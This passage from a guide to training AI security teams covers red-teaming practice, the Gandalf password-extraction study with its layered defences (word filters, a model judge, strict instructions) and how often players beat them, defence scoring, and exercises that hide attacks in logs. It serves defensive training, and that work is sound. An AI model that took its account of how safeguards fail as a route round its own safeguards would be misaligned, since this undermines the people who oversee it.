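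In NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, Karen Wetzel of the NICE programme said that the area would hold broad, basic statements, and that tasks involving AI would go into the descriptions of particular jobs. Those job descriptions are taking longer. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0*, released in April 2026, added a job in supply-chain risk but none in AI security. Managers can use the framework to check a core course for large gaps, but they have to write their own job description for an AI red teamer.

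### What red teamers do at work

Researchers seldom get to watch red teamers at work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) explains that companies treat the work as confidential and that academics usually keep their projects private until publication. The study therefore relied on interviews with 22 practitioners, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers based their questions on the participants' papers and dataset notes, so that people would be less likely to describe an idealised version of their work.

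Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, including engineers, researchers and a product manager. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. If other teams are similar, an annual course is too infrequent, because someone who joins just after it runs might work for almost a year before taking it.

Several interviewees both attacked systems and proposed repairs, jobs that security teams traditionally divide between a red team and a blue team. One described starting the day by reading about new threats, then planning tests, simulating attacks, writing a report and suggesting improvements to other departments. Training that covers only attacks would not prepare such staff to propose repairs.

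Eleven of the 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. Microsoft's team does use its own tool, PyRIT, to generate attacks and score replies, perhaps partly because Microsoft could build it around its own needs. Even so, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could judge replies for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but were less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity. Staff should learn to check a sample of any tool's results by hand and to recognise when they need a specialist, since both skills will still be useful after the tool is replaced.

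Managers also influence what red teamers find. One interviewee's bosses liked his team's fabricated weather disasters and thought of using them for publicity, but later angrily ordered the team to stop. He concluded that "they want the blue team to win." Training testers can't solve this problem, so the people who receive the findings also need training, at least enough to understand that a test that finds nothing may have been weak.

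Both studies rely on what people say about their own work. Ren and colleagues recruited participants in one country through social networks and personal referrals, so their interviews show that these problems occur but not how common they are.

### Practising against defences that change

Trainees who always attack the same system may learn only how that system fails. In Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, players try to get a language model to reveal a password, and the game varies the defence. More than a million people have played since May 2023.

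For a research version that ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, assigned each player at random to one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot limited to certain topics. Players then worked through six levels:

1. The model has no instruction to keep the password secret.
2. A short instruction forbids it to reveal the password.
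3. The next three levels come in random order. One adds a filter for certain words, another a second language model that judges each exchange, and the third has a longer and stricter instruction.
4. The last level combines the filter, the judge and the strict instruction.

The researchers collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. On average, players solved more levels with the general chatbot than with the summariser or the topic chatbot. But of those who reached the last level, only 2.9% beat it with the general chatbot, compared with 6.3% with the summariser and 6.4% with the topic chatbot. This is probably because the two narrower applications eliminated weaker players earlier, so those who reached the last level were more skilled.

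The three middle defences caught different attacks. When the researchers sent the final prompt from each session to all three, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against every one. They also simulated a defence that ends the session after three suspicious prompts. This stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the fixed defences, because most players had made several clumsy attempts before they succeeded. Analysts reading logs can likewise look at the whole session as well as the prompt that worked.

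Pfister and colleagues combine a defence's effects on attackers and on legitimate users in one score:

V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R

A defence can be scored as (1 − λ)Q + λR, where Q is the share of attackers who fail, R is the share of legitimate users who finish without being blocked, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to those users. Suppose a strict defence stops 98% of attackers and lets 80% of users finish, while a lenient one stops 90% and lets 95% finish. If λ is 0.5, the lenient defence scores higher, at 0.925 to 0.89. If λ is 0.2, as it might be for a system that controls machinery, the strict one scores higher, at 0.944 to 0.91. Developers in training can choose λ before they see the results, which makes them decide what the system is for.

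They should also collect their own harmless requests. For most of Gandalf's defences, R depended heavily on whether the researchers used 1,000 ordinary prompts or 60 borderline ones. Strict instructions also shortened the model's answers even when nothing blocked them, a drawback that R doesn't measure.

Gandalf is practical for training because success is unambiguous, since a player either has the password or doesn't, and nobody has to produce harmful content. A team can build a small version with an invented secret and change the defence between rounds without telling trainees what changed. But the researchers acknowledge that extracting a password is a narrow task. It also gives little practice against safety training, which doesn't teach models to protect a password the way it teaches them to refuse a request for a weapon.

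The study tested defences. Nobody measured whether players improved or whether skill at the game helped them with other attacks, so although Gandalf is a well-tested exercise, its effect as training is unknown.

### A sample year for ten people

The plan below is an untested example. It assumes a team of five analysts who read logs and incoming reports, three developers who maintain the guard and the test suite, and two red teamers.

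| Hours per person | Analyst | Developer | Red teamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core course | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| Twelve monthly updates | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Four quarterly exercises | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Practice for the role | 6 | 14 | 46 |
| Total | 40 | 48 | 100 |

The whole team would spend 544 hours. If each person works about 1,700 hours a year, that is a little over 3% of the team's time.

The core course takes four half-days in January and covers subjects that change slowly. On the first day, staff learn how models work and draw up a threat model of their own system. On the second, they study attack families, using examples marked with their dates. On the third, they plan and run a small experiment that compares plain requests with the same requests inside an attack, repeating each one. The fourth day covers reporting, law and authorisation, and ends with a mock case about a tester who exceeded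 her permission. Red teamers spend another eight hours on safe handling and planning. New staff take the course when they join, from recordings and with a colleague if necessary.

Each monthly update lasts half an hour and draws on the team's intake log. The presenter explains one or two confirmed jailbreaks by family, reports any change to the model or its safeguards, and names something staff can now forget, so that the course material doesn't just keep growing. A different person presents each month, so everyone presents at least once a year.

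The exercises take place in March, June, September and December. Each uses a member of a known attack family that the staff haven't seen, with a harmless secret as its target:

1. One red teamer writes the attack and confirms that it works on a test copy of the system.
2. She mixes the attack into a log of harmless traffic and gives the log to the analysts without telling them how many attacks it contains.
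3. The analysts flag what they find, name the family and write a report.
4. The developers update the guard using only that report, then measure what it misses and what it wrongly blocks.
5. The other red teamer, who hasn't seen the original attack, tries to get past the updated guard.

If the developers can't reproduce the attack from the report, the analysts know what they left out. The last step follows advice from Bullwinkel and colleagues, who think that alternating between attack and repair probably makes attacks harder than a single round of testing does. The red teamers swap places each quarter.

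The remaining hours vary by job. Analysts spend six hours reading difficult log entries in pairs and comparing their verdicts. Developers spend 14 hours building guard updates and testing them on harmless requests. The red teamers' 46 hours would cover the SANS or Learn Prompting course and leave time to practise on unfamiliar systems. A team with less time should shorten this individual practice before it drops an exercise, because only the exercises show whether each person's work is usable by the next.

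### Testing transfer instead of recall

A quiz on last month's jailbreaks measures memory. To find out whether trainees can apply what they learned, the assessor has to give them attacks they have never seen, for the same reason that testers keep some attacks from the people who train a classifier. The results below are invented:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Known wordings recognised | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
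| Unseen wordings from known families | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Attacks from an untaught family | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 3 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Analyst B is more likely than Analyst A to notice next month's jailbreak, even though A would score higher on the quiz. The last row shows whether an analyst did well by flagging everything. With so few items, a difference of 9 to 15 could still be luck, so the team should add up several quarters of results before judging anyone.

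Spotting an attack is only one of the skills to test. An assessor can give a trainee an unfamiliar finding and ask how she would confirm it. A good answer would apply the experimental method from the core course and say what result would change her mind. The assessor can also describe an ingenious attack with trivial consequences and a crude one that exposes customer data, then ask which to fix first. This tests whether the trainee ranks findings by impact instead of technical complexity, as Graduate School USA teaches. The test for red teamers should include a point where their written permission ends, because stopping there is part of the job.

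To measure improvement, a team can prepare two sets of attacks of similar difficulty. Half the staff take set A before the training and set B some weeks afterwards, and the other half take them in the opposite order. If one set is easier, the difference roughly cancels out across the two groups.

The commercial exams are probably better than a quiz. OffSec's exam is a simulated attack on a company's systems, and Learn Prompting lets candidates use notes, so memorised lists should help less. Neither provider says how far the exam attacks differ from those in the course, so it is unclear how much the exams test candidates' ability to apply what they learned to new attacks.

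The five courses, the interview studies and the Gandalf research include no controlled comparison of training methods, so they can't show which training helps staff keep pace with new jailbreaks, or whether a monthly update works better than an annual course. The sample year is therefore based on judgement and on analogy with testing classifiers.

A ten-person team is too small to establish on its own whether monthly updates help staff catch unfamiliar attacks. Suppose it gave the updates to five people chosen at random, then tested all ten on the same unfamiliar attack. If all five who received the updates caught it and two of the others did, a difference that large would still arise by chance about one time in six even if the updates had no effect. Several organisations would have to pool their results, using the same exercises and deciding beforehand what to measure.

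### Where training goes wrong

Courses easily turn into lists of techniques, because lists are simple to write and to test staff on. SANS's syllabus lists ten jailbreak techniques, each to be taught with its measured success rate, but that rate applies only to the model tested and the date of the test. Working from a list can also narrow what staff look for. Ren and colleagues interviewed someone at a large social media company whose team of four each monitored a separate set of keywords. Their meetings covered only those keywords, so a new kind of harm might have been nobody's responsibility.

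It is harder to notice when lab exercises become outdated. A fixed virtual machine gives every student the same result and lets them repeat the exercise at home. But an attack that works only on an old model gives students false confidence, as does a defence that stops only old attacks. Someone should run every exercise against the current system before each course. Exercises that no longer work can stay as puzzles in which trainees work out whether the model, the guard or the tool has changed.

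Many small teams depend on one enthusiast who follows the forums and knows which posters are reliable. When that person leaves the team, it loses their sources and judgement. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which reorganisations disrupted the institutional memory of teams working on responsible AI. A team can reduce the risk by assigning a second person to each source and recording the reasons for each severity rating. Having staff take turns presenting the monthly updates also helps, because each presenter has to learn to use the log.

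Training can also spread the jailbreaks it is meant to stop. Staff may copy a working prompt into slides, email it to colleagues or paste it into a chat channel where an AI assistant processes it while summarising messages. Live prompts should be kept in a restricted store that records who opens them, and slides can describe an attack by its family and effect. Automated tools such as PyRIT need similar controls because they can jailbreak a model without a person writing each prompt. Most trainees never need a harmful payload. One of Learn Prompting's three projects covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, so a manager should decide whether a person's work requires it before enrolling them.

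Harmful content can also wear people down. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that red teamers may see disproportionate amounts of disturbing material and need mental health support and ways to disengage. In one set of Microsoft tests, staff played users in distress, including people who talked about harming themselves. Ren and colleagues report that such work falls disproportionately on marginalised people, especially in organisations that offer little support. One of the two women in their study said she felt uncomfortable when a male colleague presented pornographic material to the team, and that the atmosphere was more normal when a woman did so.

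Managers should agree on limits before an exercise begins. Staff should know roughly what they will see, be able to withdraw without giving a reason, and have time afterwards for other work. Disturbing tasks shouldn't automatically go to the newest or most junior person, who may find it hardest to refuse. If a team has only two red teamers, a third person should be able to take over, because otherwise either might feel unable to step back.
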